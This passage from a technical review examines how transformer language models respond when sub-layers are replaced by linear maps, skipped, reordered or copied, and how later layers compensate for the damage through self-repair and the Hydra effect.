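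Whipp's other one-sided layers (layer 1 of GPT-2 and layers 3 and 11 of both Pythia and llama-160m) fit this account fairly well. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes one set of sub-layers that creates the massive values and another that removes them. But Whipp attributes the pattern to outlier features, which are coordinates with large values on most tokens, and did not repeat the fits without the first token of each segment, though that would be an easy check. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) computes a similar score after leaving out every token whose squared length is more than 20 times the layer's median.

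The same few tokens probably explain much of the damage in Salfati's projection test on GPT-2. Perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441 when the test kept only eight directions, which hold about 95% of the variance. Salfati used 256-token segments. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* gives a range of lengths for such tokens that includes 50 times the length of the others. If the first token's vector is that long, it accounts for about 91% of the total squared length in a segment. Keeping 95% of the total could then mean keeping less than half of the variance among the other 255 tokens, so a large rise in perplexity would be unsurprising. GPT-2 is an extreme case. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that models with very large activations in their middle layers need only one or two directions to reach between 50% and 90% of the variance there, while models such as Llama 3 8B need hundreds.

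Even so, perplexity tripled under the projection that kept 99.9% of the variance and, on the same assumption, about 99% of the variance among ordinary tokens. Salfati's conclusion that variance is a poor guide to importance still holds, but the explanation for it doesn't work. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to it, and reports about the same sensitivity in all 768 directions. Importance would then be as concentrated as variance, and keeping the eight directions with the most variance would have been nearly enough to preserve perplexity.

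Large variance doesn't mean that a component is unimportant, either. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero (at most four entries in the stream for each text), perplexity became infinite. When they set the same entries to their average values, it stayed at 5.47. The model depends heavily on these values, but only as constants. A surrogate that reproduces them may get nearly all of its R² from copying a constant, which doesn't show how the sub-layer treats the other tokens.

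### When a good fit does damage and a bad one doesn't

The next table shows, for some of Whipp's swaps, how well the linear map fits the layer and how much the swap raises perplexity. Because the models start from different perplexities, the last column converts each rise into the increase in average loss.

| Sub-layer replaced | R² | Starting perplexity | Rise in perplexity | Rise in average loss |
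|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.79 | 64 | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 0.95 | 64 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 0.67 | 64 | 5.5 | 0.08 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 0.96 | 41 | 76 | 1.05 |
| llama-160m, layer 3 | 0.98 | 41 | 40 | 0.68 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, two layers, one at a time | 0.04–0.07 | 19.8 | 2.9–5.1 | 0.14–0.23 |

(GPT-2's layer 2 is missing because the preprint gives its cost as 0.77 in one passage and assigns the same figure to layer 1 in a table.)

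R² counts every error of a given length equally, and the rest of the network does not. Let $e$ be the error that the map makes in the sub-layer's output at one position, $g$ the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that output, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. For small errors the change in loss is about

$$\Delta L \approx e\,g^{\top} + \tfrac12\, e H e^{\top},$$

whereas R² depends only on the average of $e e^{\top}$, the squared length. If the loss curves a hundred times more steeply in one direction than in another, an error in the steep direction has a hundred times the second-order effect of an equally long error in the other. Least squares has no information about $g$ or $H$, so it may leave its errors exactly where they hurt most.

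The best evidence comes from comparing replacements for the same layer of the same model. At layer 0 of llama-160m, adding Whipp's sixteen products to the linear map raised R² by only 0.002, but it cut the damage from 76 points of perplexity to 43. At layer 3 the same addition cut it from 40 to 12. The later layers evidently rely on the little that the products recovered. Whipp's finding that products explain little of the remainder therefore holds for its variance, but at these layers they account for a good part of its effect on predictions.

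In Whipp's survey, replacing early layers does the most damage, perhaps because every later layer works on what they produce. Replacing layer 0 of Pythia causes a loss of 52 points, even though its fit is broad and nearly linear. GPT-2 is an exception. Its layer 0 has a worse fit than layer 0 of either other model, but replacing it causes a loss of only 2.6 points.

The TinyLlama figures should be read with more caution, and Whipp treats them as only a rough indication. The median R² for a single coordinate was −0.02 in one layer and −0.21 in the other. On the data used to fit it, a linear map can always do at least as well as predicting the mean, so a negative score on held-out data usually indicates overfitting. TinyLlama's vectors have 2,048 entries, so with 12,000 tokens to fit on, the low end of what Whipp used for the other models, least squares would score about −0.2 on a target unrelated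 to the input. A measured value of 0.05 could then correspond to a true linear share of about 0.2.

Whichever figure is right, the map missed most of what these sub-layers compute, yet the average loss rose much less than it did for the two llama-160m sub-layers with nearly perfect fits. TinyLlama can apparently do without much of what either sub-layer computes, at least on Wikipedia text. Whipp doesn't report how much the loss would rise if the sub-layers were skipped, so it isn't clear that the linear map contributed anything.

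### Costs in GPT-2 and Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters

Balogh made the same kind of swap, one feed-forward sub-layer at a time, in six models of similar or larger size. The increases in perplexity reported here are percentages of each model's original perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Starting perplexity | Cheapest layer tested | Most expensive layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 34.8 | Layer 8: +1.6% | Layer 23: +12.3% |
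| GPT-2 Large | 30.6 | Layer 5: +0.38% | Layer 31: +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 45.1 | Layer 5: +8.6% | Layer 2: +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 29.5 | Layer 12: +3.1% | Layer 6: +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 23.2 | Layer 6: +7.4% | Layer 2: +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 17.7 | Layer 10: +1.9% | Layer 0: +513.2% |

Balogh tested every layer of GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, all but the first layer of GPT-2 Medium, and only five or six layers of each smaller Pythia model. Replacing any single layer of GPT-2 Large degrades performance only slightly. In Pythia-2.8B, the degradation is less than 4% for each of layers 7 to 15 and larger for layers near both ends. By the preprint's own figures, it is at least 4% for every middle layer tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, although Balogh states that every model has middle layers below that level.

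The 513% increase in perplexity at layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B, from about 18 to about 109, is by far the largest. Balogh interprets it as a sharp threshold that appears somewhere between 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, but Pythia's architecture suggests a simpler explanation. Its attention and feed-forward sub-layers run in parallel, and position information enters only through attention. The feed-forward part of layer 0 therefore receives only the normalised vector of the current token, which makes it a lookup table with one entry for each token in the vocabulary.

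Balogh's sample of 10,000 tokens probably contains only two or three thousand distinct tokens, and the matrix for Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 rows. With roughly as many rows as distinct inputs, least squares can fit almost every token in the sample and still give very inaccurate outputs for tokens outside it. Balogh's ridge penalty may be too weak to prevent this. GPT-2 would not have this problem because its attention runs first and mixes context into the input. The catastrophic result for Pythia-2.8B may therefore reflect the size of the sample more than the nonlinearity of the layer. Refitting the map on a few hundred thousand tokens would settle this.

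Both preprints tested Pythia-160m, and their results also suggest that layer 0 is unusually sensitive to the details of the fit. At layer 2 they report similar rises, 56 points in Whipp and about 53 in Balogh. At layer 0, Whipp reports a rise of 52 points, but Balogh reports 16.9%, or about 8 points.

Whipp and Balogh also disagree about why GPT-2 and Pythia differ. Whipp holds that linearity is learned and does not follow from the architecture, while Balogh thinks the architecture is the likely explanation. In GPT-2, attention has already combined information from other tokens before the feed-forward part of a layer runs, whereas in Pythia the feed-forward part runs without that layer's attention output. Whipp's comparison rules out activation function and model size as explanations, but it can't rule out architecture, because the two models arrange their sub-layers and encode position differently.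 They also differ in training data, which weakens Balogh's case just as much. Fitting the same maps to several training runs of a single architecture would show how much of the profile is learned, but neither preprint does this.

### What an average over tokens hides

For layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh measured how much the loss on each token changed when the linear map replaced the layer. The median change was only 0.003, but the 95th percentile was 0.45, so the probability of the correct next token fell by at least 36% on one token in twenty.

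These figures also imply that improvements on some tokens offset increases in loss on others. Replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, or average loss by about 0.016 to 0.025. The 5% of tokens with the largest increases contribute at least 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 to that average. The change in loss over the other 95% must therefore average about zero, and since the median change is slightly positive, some of those tokens must become noticeably easier to predict.

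Balogh describes tokens whose loss hardly changes as cases of nearly linear computation, but a small change in loss shows only that the map's error did not matter for predicting that token. The sub-layer's output may have been far from the map's, in a direction that the later layers ignore or correct. The loss on a token that was very easy or hopeless to predict will also change little, whether or not the two outputs are close.

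If a model could easily recognise in advance the tokens whose loss would rise most under the linear map, it could use the map for all the others. Balogh trained small classifiers, called gates, to choose between the map and the full sub-layer at each position. The simplest gate, a logistic regression on the sub-layer's input vector, was trained to separate tokens whose loss rose by less than the median from those whose loss rose by more. Given one token of each kind, the gates ranked the pair correctly only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They still sent 25% to 56% of positions through the linear map in GPT-2 Medium with less than 1% degradation.

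Choosing positions at random would do nearly as well at many layers. If replacing the sub-layer at every position raises perplexity by 2%, replacing it at a random 40% of positions should raise it by about 0.8%. Balogh also reports that perplexity fell slightly below the original at 4 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium and 11 of 36 layers of GPT-2 Large, and infers that the full sub-layers were doing harm there. The largest improvement in GPT-2 Medium was 0.10%, measured on 12,000 tokens. Balogh picked the best of four gate designs at each layer and gives no margins of error, so improvements this small could come from the selection.

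Knowing the token doesn't help much in predicting where the map will fail. Thirteen simple features of each token, such as its frequency, part of speech and position, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how much worse the model did with the map, and the tokens where the map did worst in one text were not the same in another. Balogh concludes that the failures depend on context, because a gate given only what earlier layers had added to the token's vector did about as well as one given the whole vector. At layer 12, though, that gate scored 57.5%, and a gate given only the token's original vector scored 56.8%. Both scores are close to guessing, so the comparison doesn't show much about what makes the map fail.

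It seems much easier to predict where the map fits badly than where using it harms the model's predictions. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, Balogh sorted tokens by the length of the map's error and looked for hidden units whose activity tracked it. One unit was active on 0.4% of tokens in the quarter with the smallest errors and on 80.7% of tokens in the twentieth with the largest. Seven other units showed the opposite pattern. Removing the whole sub-layer raised perplexity by 10.1% when all seven were active and by 43.3% when none were. An untrained copy of the model didn't show this pattern, so the pattern must come from training.

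A single unit is a good indicator of where the linear map is far off, while a classifier given the whole input vector barely predicts where the loss will rise. A large error in the sub-layer's output often does no harm to the next-token prediction, and a small one sometimes does a lot. The contrast with the gates is inexact, because the two experiments used different sizes of GPT-2 and extreme groups are easier to tell apart than the halves above and below a median.

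## Skipping and reordering layers

If replacing a middle layer with even a poor linear map does little harm, the model may hardly need that layer. Skipping the layer tests this directly. Reordering the layers tests how much each one depends on what its neighbours have just added to the residual stream. Researchers ran both experiments on image networks before trying them on language models.

### Deleting and shuffling blocks in image networks

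Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from trained image classifiers. Each block of a residual network adds its output to its input, as a transformer layer does. Their main network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and sorted small images into ten classes. They also trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without residual connections. Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting a block of the residual network had no noticeable effect, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest. After ten deletions, the residual network's error rate was about 0.2, compared with 0.9 for guessing. When they swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, the error rate rose smoothly as the order moved further from the original.

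They explain this by counting paths. A signal can pass through each block or bypass it, so 54 blocks give $2^{54}$ paths, and every deletion halves the number. Ten deletions leave about a thousandth of them (the paper says a millionth, apparently a slip). The number of paths is evidently a poor measure of the damage, and path length may matter more. During training, most of the gradient came through paths 10 to 34 layers deep, or about 5 to 17 blocks. Between 69% and 91% of paths that long, depending on their exact length, avoid any given block and so survive its deletion.

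Dividing a network into separate paths is exact only if the blocks are linear. For two linear blocks, $x(I+A_1)(I+A_2)$ expands into $x + xA_1 + xA_2 + xA_1A_2$, with one term for each path. A nonlinear block's output for a sum of inputs is not the sum of its outputs for each input, so for real networks the ensemble is an analogy. The deletions worked in networks with many nonlinear operations, and their success would be no more surprising if every block were strongly nonlinear.

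### Removing layers from language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion experiment on a transformer language model. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other single layer barely raised perplexity. Lad and colleagues extended this to GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters, tested on a million tokens of text. After skipping a layer or swapping neighbouring layers, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, excluding changes to the first layer, which had catastrophic results. Models with more layers were more robust. GPT-2 tolerated the changes better than Pythia, possibly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and may encourage redundancy, or because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

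Skipping a single layer provides a baseline for the linear surrogates. In Garcia's tests on GPT-2 Medium, skipping layer 5, 13 or 15 raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 5.1% to 6.5%. Balogh's linear maps, which replaced only the feed-forward part of layers 2 to 15 in the same model, raised it by 1.6% to 2.5%. The two studies evaluated the model differently, and a whole layer includes attention, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure what the maps contributed. But the skipping results suggest that even a useless surrogate for the feed-forward part might have raised perplexity by only a few per cent.

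Other studies removed many layers at once, mainly to make models cheaper to run. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) deleted the block of consecutive layers whose output vector was closest in direction to its input vector. The study tested this on seven models with 32 to 80 layers, briefly retraining each one afterward on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly flat until the share of layers removed reached a threshold, then fell to the level of random guessing. The threshold was 45% to 55% for Llama 2 models, about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models of the time.

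Healing improved MMLU accuracy modestly but reduced next-token loss a lot. Without healing, the loss reached the level of guessing at about the same fraction of removed layers as the MMLU score did. With healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily, even past the point where the MMLU score had collapsed. Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last one. This did badly before healing, but after healing it did almost as well as choosing the layers carefully. They conclude that healing repairs the mismatch where the two remaining parts of the model meet and adds little knowledge. The unhealed scores are therefore better evidence of how the deleted layers worked. Accuracy on mathematical problems and commonsense questions also fell as soon as any layers were removed.

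Men, Xu and colleagues, in *ShortGPT* (2024), report keeping about 90% of a model's performance after removing about 25% of its parameters. They chose the layers by a score called Block Influence, which *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) writes out as

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1-\operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{x^{l-1}\cdot x^{l}}{\lVert x^{l-1}\rVert\,\lVert x^{l}\rVert}\right),$$

where $x^{l-1}$ and $x^{l}$ are the vectors entering and leaving layer $l$, and the mean runs over tokens. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An update a tenth as long as the input and at right angles to it turns the vector by less than 6 degrees, for a score of 0.005. Like the linearity score, Block Influence therefore depends heavily on how small the update is. It also ignores any change in the vector's length, and it can't show whether later layers rely on the small change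 in direction.

The score can be badly misleading for this reason. Garcia used it to choose three layers of Llama 3.1 8B to remove, and removing the chosen layers, 2, 3 and 5, raised perplexity by 490%. Removing three arbitrary layers from the middle raised it by 40%. Gromov and colleagues usually found the smallest changes in direction among the deeper layers, so differences in how the two studies computed the angle may have contributed to the choice of such early layers. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that Block Influence was still a better guide to which layers to skip than a measure of how much each layer changes the state accumulated over the full depth. Across eight models, the accumulated measure correlated with how many layers a model could lose, though less reliably when the study counted the lost layers as a share of depth.

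### Swapping, shuffling and running layers in parallel

Lad and colleagues designed their layer swaps to be closely comparable with skips. If the layers normally run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the swapped model runs 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 and the matching skip runs 1, 2, 4, 5, so the only difference is that the swapped model still runs layer 3, one place late. In the middle of every model they tested, the swap changed the predictions less than the skip did, as measured by KL divergence, so the delayed layer must still add something useful. Lad and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that some operations in the network commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter.

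Sun and colleagues, who compare layers to painters working on one canvas, left the first and last few layers of Llama 2 7B alone and rearranged a growing stretch around the centre, without retraining. They scored each version by its median over five benchmarks, scaled so that 0 matched random guessing and 1 matched the full model's performance. They also tested BERT-Large, but its standard evaluation includes fine-tuning, so those scores partly reflect healing.

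Running the middle layers in random order (averaged over ten shuffles) did less damage than running them in reverse, and both did less damage than skipping them. Random order may do less damage than reversal because it keeps about half of all pairs of layers in their original order, while reversal keeps none. All these changes degraded performance gradually, with the largest losses in reasoning and arithmetic. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering.

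Sun and colleagues then fed the same input to all the middle layers at once and passed on the average of their outputs. This worked better than skipping the layers but worse than reversing their order. The best variant they tried ran the parallel layers three times, feeding each average back in as the next input. They had expected repetition to help because some layers may contribute only after others have prepared the input, as a painter of wheels needs to see a car first.

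There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the improvement. If $M$ layers with updates $f_1,\dots,f_M$ all receive $x$, the average of their outputs is

$$x+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x),$$

so each layer contributes only $1/M$ of its usual update. Running the parallel group three times brings the total closer to its normal size, and about $M$ repetitions would restore it. This fits another of their results, that the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. The parallel experiment therefore changed the size of the updates as well as their order. Adding the updates instead of averaging them would show more clearly how much the layers depend on one another.

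### What tolerance to a new order shows

Let $f$ and $g$ again be the update functions of two neighbouring layers. Their output in the normal order minus their output after a swap is

$$\big[g(x+f(x))-g(x)\big]-\big[f(x+g(x))-f(x)\big]\;\approx\; J_g f - J_f g .$$

Here $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at $x$, so $J_g f$ is roughly how much $g$'s update changes because $f$ has already run. $J_f g$ is the same with the roles reversed. The approximation holds when the updates are small enough for the derivatives to stay nearly constant over them. Swapping the layers still adds both updates to the stream and changes only their effects on each other. Skipping $f$ removes both $f(x)$ and its effect on $g$, which explains why swaps are usually milder than skips.

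Linear layers do not always commute. Take a stream with two coordinates, where $f$ adds a tenth of the first coordinate to the second, and $g$ adds a tenth of the second to the first. Starting from (1, 1), the normal order, $f$ then $g$, gives (1.11, 1.10), and the swapped order gives (1.10, 1.11). The results differ because each layer's update depends on the coordinate that the other layer changes. The swap changes each coordinate by only 0.01, whereas skipping either layer changes one coordinate by at least 0.1. If the layers added the full coordinate instead of a tenth of it, the results would be (3, 2) and (2, 3), and the swap would change each coordinate by 1, as much as the smaller of the two original updates.

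Nonlinear layers can commute exactly. Let $f$ read the first of four coordinates and add $\max(0,x_1)$ to the second, while $g$ reads the third and adds $\max(0,x_3)$ to the fourth. Neither reads anything the other has written, so $J_g f$ and $J_f g$ are both zero and the order makes no difference. The same would be true for any other functions of $x_1$ and $x_3$, and even if both layers wrote to the same coordinate, as long as neither read it. In a real transformer the separation is never quite complete, because normalisation divides by the spread of the whole vector, so every layer depends slightly on everything in the stream.

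Two layers can also pass the swap test because they compute the same function, however nonlinear it is, or because the two effects are large but cancel. Even when both effects are small, they measure only how a layer's output changes when its neighbour's contribution is added at a given point. A linear surrogate has to match the layer across all the tokens in a text, whose activations differ by much more than that contribution. Order tolerance is therefore almost no guide to whether a matrix could replace the layer, and a layer that fails the swap test might still be exactly linear.

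### Copying one layer over another

Overwriting $f$ with a copy of $g$ changes the stream, to first order, by $g(x)-f(x)$, the full difference between the two updates. Interchanging $f$ and $g$ leaves a difference of only $J_g f - J_f g$. Garcia derives the same two expressions to explain why interchange usually disturbs a model less than copying.

Replacing a layer with a copy of another can even be worse than skipping it. If the two layers' updates have equal length and unrelated directions, their difference is $\sqrt2$ times as long as either, so the copy causes a larger error than skipping. The gap grows over a long stretch of layers. Nine unrelated updates of length 1 add up to a vector of length 3, so skipping all nine causes an error of length 3. If the centre layer instead runs nine times and adds the same vector each time, the error has a length of about 8.5. This may be why copying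 the centre layer over the other middle layers was by far the worst variant in the painters experiments. Sun and colleagues found that the copies pushed the stream steadily away from its usual directions, and that its variance rose sharply in the last two layers. The result shows that middle layers do different things, even though the model can do without several of them.

For both tests, Garcia measured distance as the average KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions. Copying can go in either direction, and the copying distance is the larger of the two results. In GPT-2 Medium, the two tests give similar results. Layers 4 and 5 are the closest pair by copying, at 0.036, and Garcia reports about the same distance for interchange. The results differ in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from 2025. Among 102 pairs no more than three layers apart, 18 have an interchange distance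 below 0.1, but none has a copying distance below 0.17. For layers 25 and 26, the interchange distance is 0.056 and the copying distance is 0.334.

Garcia then used each test to choose layers to skip in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table lists the skipped layers and the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Layers skipped | Chosen by | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interchange | 17: +2.5% | 25: +9.2% |
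| 1 | Copying | 32: +11.2% | 11: +9.2% |
| 1 | Chance | 10: +6.6% | 3: +20.2% |
| 3 | Interchange | 15, 17, 20: +10.2% | 24, 25, 26: +40.3% |
| 3 | Copying | 28, 31, 32: +48.1% | 9, 10, 11: +39.1% |
| 3 | Chance | 10, 20, 25: +17.2% | 14, 19, 22: +40.4% |

When three layers are removed from Qwen3-8B, choosing them by copying distance does almost five times as much damage as choosing them by interchange distance. On Llama, the two rules pick different layers but do about the same damage, even though the interchange distance is lower than the copying distance for every neighbouring pair. A large difference between the two distances therefore doesn't always affect how much damage pruning does.

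The Qwen result is less clear than it looks, because an extra restriction limited the interchange test's three choices to layers 15 to 21, where distances are low. When Garcia spread the choices over the network, the same test selected layers 17, 21 and 26. Removing them caused a degradation of 15.3%, close to the 17.2% for randomly selected layers. Much of the contrast between the tests therefore comes from how much harm it does to remove the layers chosen by copying. That choice is puzzling, because the closest pair by copying is layers 15 and 17, and removing layer 17 does little harm. On Llama, the first layer removed under each test is the earlier one in that test's closest pair, but on Qwen3-8B this is true of neither test, so the selection rule may matter as much as the choice of test.

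However, in a smaller run on Qwen3-8B, Garcia found that copying distance predicted the damage from removing a layer better than interchange distance did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62 over all the pairs tested. On Pythia-1.4B, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.48. Copying distance may rank layers well overall but still fail for the few at the top of the list, which are the ones a pruning method removes.

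Interchanging two layers doesn't test whether the model needs either of them, because both still run. Garcia argues for using interchange to choose which layers to remove, on the grounds that layers whose order doesn't matter contribute almost independently, so removing the weaker one does little harm. But a layer that doesn't depend at all on its neighbour can still add something that no other layer supplies.

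Garcia also tracked the two distances through the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Before training, copying distance exceeded interchange distance by an average of about 0.035 across neighbouring pairs of layers in both models. By the end of training, the average gap was 0.263 in the smaller model and 0.403 in the larger one, though it did not grow at every checkpoint. A few pairs account for most of the average gap. In the larger model, the median gap is 0.067 and the largest is 2.36.

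These gaps are differences between two distances, so they can grow simply because both distances grow. An untrained model's predictions are nearly uninformative, and no change to its layers can alter them much. In 24-layer models that Garcia trained from scratch, interchange distance rose from about 0.4 of copying distance to between 0.7 and 0.8 over 30,000 steps, averaged over pairs at all separations, so the gap shrank relative to copying distance. The growing gaps in Pythia may mostly reflect the model's increasing sensitivity to damage.

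In the same experiments, interchange was not always milder than copying, although Garcia states that it was in every combination tested. In a 16-layer model trained from scratch with the rotary position encoding that Qwen and Llama use, the median ratio of interchange to copying distance was 0.35 for neighbours and 1.16 for layers three apart. This may be because interchanging more distant layers reverses the order of more pairs. Interchanging neighbours reverses one pair, but interchanging layers three apart also moves both past the two layers in between, which reverses five pairs. Each reversal adds a term of the form $J_g f - J_f g$, while copying still replaces only one update. Position encoding seems to matter less. The ratio also rose with distance in a matching model without rotary encoding, and switching off the rotation in Qwen3-8B did not remove the gap.

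### Where the pattern fails

The first layer is the clearest exception. In Lad and colleagues' tests, skipping it or swapping it with the second layer made almost all of the models' predictions uncertain. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia measured a copying distance of 2.60 between layers 0 and 1, about 70 times the distance between layers 4 and 5. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, since every later layer depends on input that has already passed through it. In Sun and colleagues' similarity measurements on the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, layer 0 formed its own group, layers 1 to 3 formed a second, and most of the rest formed a large middle group that ended one or two layers before the output.

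The last layer is usually indispensable as well, and Gromov and colleagues advise never removing it. The effect of swapping the last two layers depends on the model. It was catastrophic in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. The swap formula may explain the difference, because the damage depends on how strongly each layer reacts to what the other adds. Garcia estimated the largest factor by which each layer's update can magnify a small change in its input. For the last two layers, this factor was about 11 and 12 in Pythia-410M, but only 1.0 and 2.2 in GPT-2 Medium. At layer 0 it was 15 and 18. These are worst cases, and the neighbouring layer's update may not lie in the direction that the layer magnifies most. Garcia's copying results for the last layer of GPT-2 Medium are inconclusive, since the preprint puts 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs below 0.1 and every pair that includes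 the last layer above 2.

A few interior layers are as hard to remove as those at the ends. Skipping layer 6 of Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 73.9%, slightly more than skipping the last layer did, while skipping layer 7 raised it by 9.6%. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, copying distance jumps to 0.83 at layer 13, between two groups of layers that are close to one another. Layer 6 of Qwen3-8B could write the model's massive activations, the few huge values that Llama 2 7B can't work without. Restoring only those values after skipping the layer would test this.

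## Redundancy and compensation between layers

A model that loses a middle layer and still predicts well has some kind of redundancy, but researchers use that word for at least four things. The layer may add very little, another layer may do the same computation, later layers may change their output once the layer is gone, or training may have left the model with more depth than it uses. In each case, skipping the layer can have little effect on the model's predictions, so replacing it with a linear map may have little effect too, whatever function the layer computes.

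### Four kinds of redundancy

The simplest kind of redundancy is a layer whose update is small. Suppose a layer's only effect is to add 0.02 to the logit of the correct next token (the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability). Skipping the layer lowers the logit by 0.02, and nothing else in the model has to change. To check for this, a researcher can skip the layer twice, once with all later updates held at their recorded values and once with those updates recomputed. If the predictions barely change either time, the layer's contribution is small.

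Two layers can also duplicate each other's work. Suppose two layers write $a$ and $b$ into the residual stream, each equal to 1 when the text is in French, and a later layer needs only one of these signals, so it uses $\min(1, a+b)$. On French text, skipping either layer leaves this value at 1, but skipping both reduces it to 0. The duplication shows up when skipping both layers does far more damage than the two single skips added together.

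A compensating layer makes up for an earlier layer's contribution only when that contribution is missing. Suppose layer A adds 2 to the logit, and a later layer B adds 2 only if A's contribution is missing. Skipping either layer alone leaves the logit unchanged, and skipping both lowers it by 2. Layers that duplicate each other's work produce the same pattern, but measuring B's output with and without A distinguishes the two cases. If B duplicates A, its output is the same in both runs, whereas if B compensates for A, its output goes from 0 to 2 when A is skipped.

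Under-used depth is a property of the whole model and its training. A 48-layer model might take 48 small steps to do what a 24-layer model of the same width could learn to do in 24. Removing half of the layers from the trained 48-layer model could still ruin it, because every step matters, so skipping layers gives only indirect evidence about under-used depth. A more direct test is to train models of different depths, or to change the training method, and compare the results.

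### How much of the damage later layers repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) studied compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It used 1,209 prompts completed by a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and compared two measures of a sub-layer's importance. The direct effect is what the sub-layer's output itself adds to the logit of the model's top token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the output is replaced and the rest of the model can respond. The study used replacement outputs recorded on other prompts, a method known as resample ablation.

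For most prompts and layers, the total effect of the damage was smaller than the direct effect. If later layers build on the lost output, their outputs should get worse too, and the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect. The response was strongest after damage to an attention sub-layer in the middle of the network, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

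Both attention and feed-forward sub-layers compensated for the damage. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, one later attention sub-layer increased its contribution, which they call the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward sub-layers normally lower the top token's logit, and after the damage they lowered it less. Attention accounted for much of the response when the damage was in an early layer, but when it was at layer 23, almost all of the response came from the feed-forward sub-layers.

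Only the attention response clearly fits the description of a backup. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by removing $0.7x$. Removing the first component lowers the logit by only $0.3x$, so the measured repair is 70%, although the later component follows the same rule as before and could even be exactly linear. The first component's net contribution was already $0.3x$, and the drop in the logit measures that correctly. With a true backup, the drop understates what the component does in the intact model. The figure of 70% combines the two kinds of response, so it doesn't measure the model's spare capacity.

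DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation, though it may still strengthen compensation in GPT-2. The experiment tracked only a single logit on factual prompts, so later layers may have restored that logit without restoring other information that the damaged sub-layer normally supplies.

Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads on general text, in models that included Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 7B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found some self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely between tokens. On some tokens the other components overcompensated, and the prediction improved without the head. An average rate of repair therefore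 can't be used to correct estimates of how much skipping a component harms predictions on a particular text.

Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, which no one would call a backup. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number, $S'$ instead of $S$, and so enlarges everything that remains:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

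where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. With a logit of 15, a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit falls by only 0.21. But the normalisation enlarges the other tokens' logits too. If the runner-up had a logit of 13 and the head did not affect it, it rises to 13.26, and the correct token's lead shrinks by 0.47. For the choice between the two leading tokens, almost nothing has been repaired.

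Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Before averaging, they set negative shares to zero and shares above 100% to 100%. Because the shares are very noisy, setting the negative ones to zero probably inflates the estimate. In one head of Pythia-160M, normalisation amplified the remaining logits on 91% of the tokens tested after resample ablation, and on all of them after the head's output was set to zero. Skipping a layer also sets its output to zero, so it may cause more of this apparent repair than a surrogate that keeps the residual stream at its usual length.

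They traced another part of the repair to small numbers of hidden units in the last feed-forward sub-layer. On over 40% of the tokens tested for one head in Llama 7B, the most active repairing unit out of 11,008 restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Many of these units normally reduce the logit and do so less when the head is removed, like the component that removes $0.7x$. The repairing units vary with the text, and in Pythia-160M no unit was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

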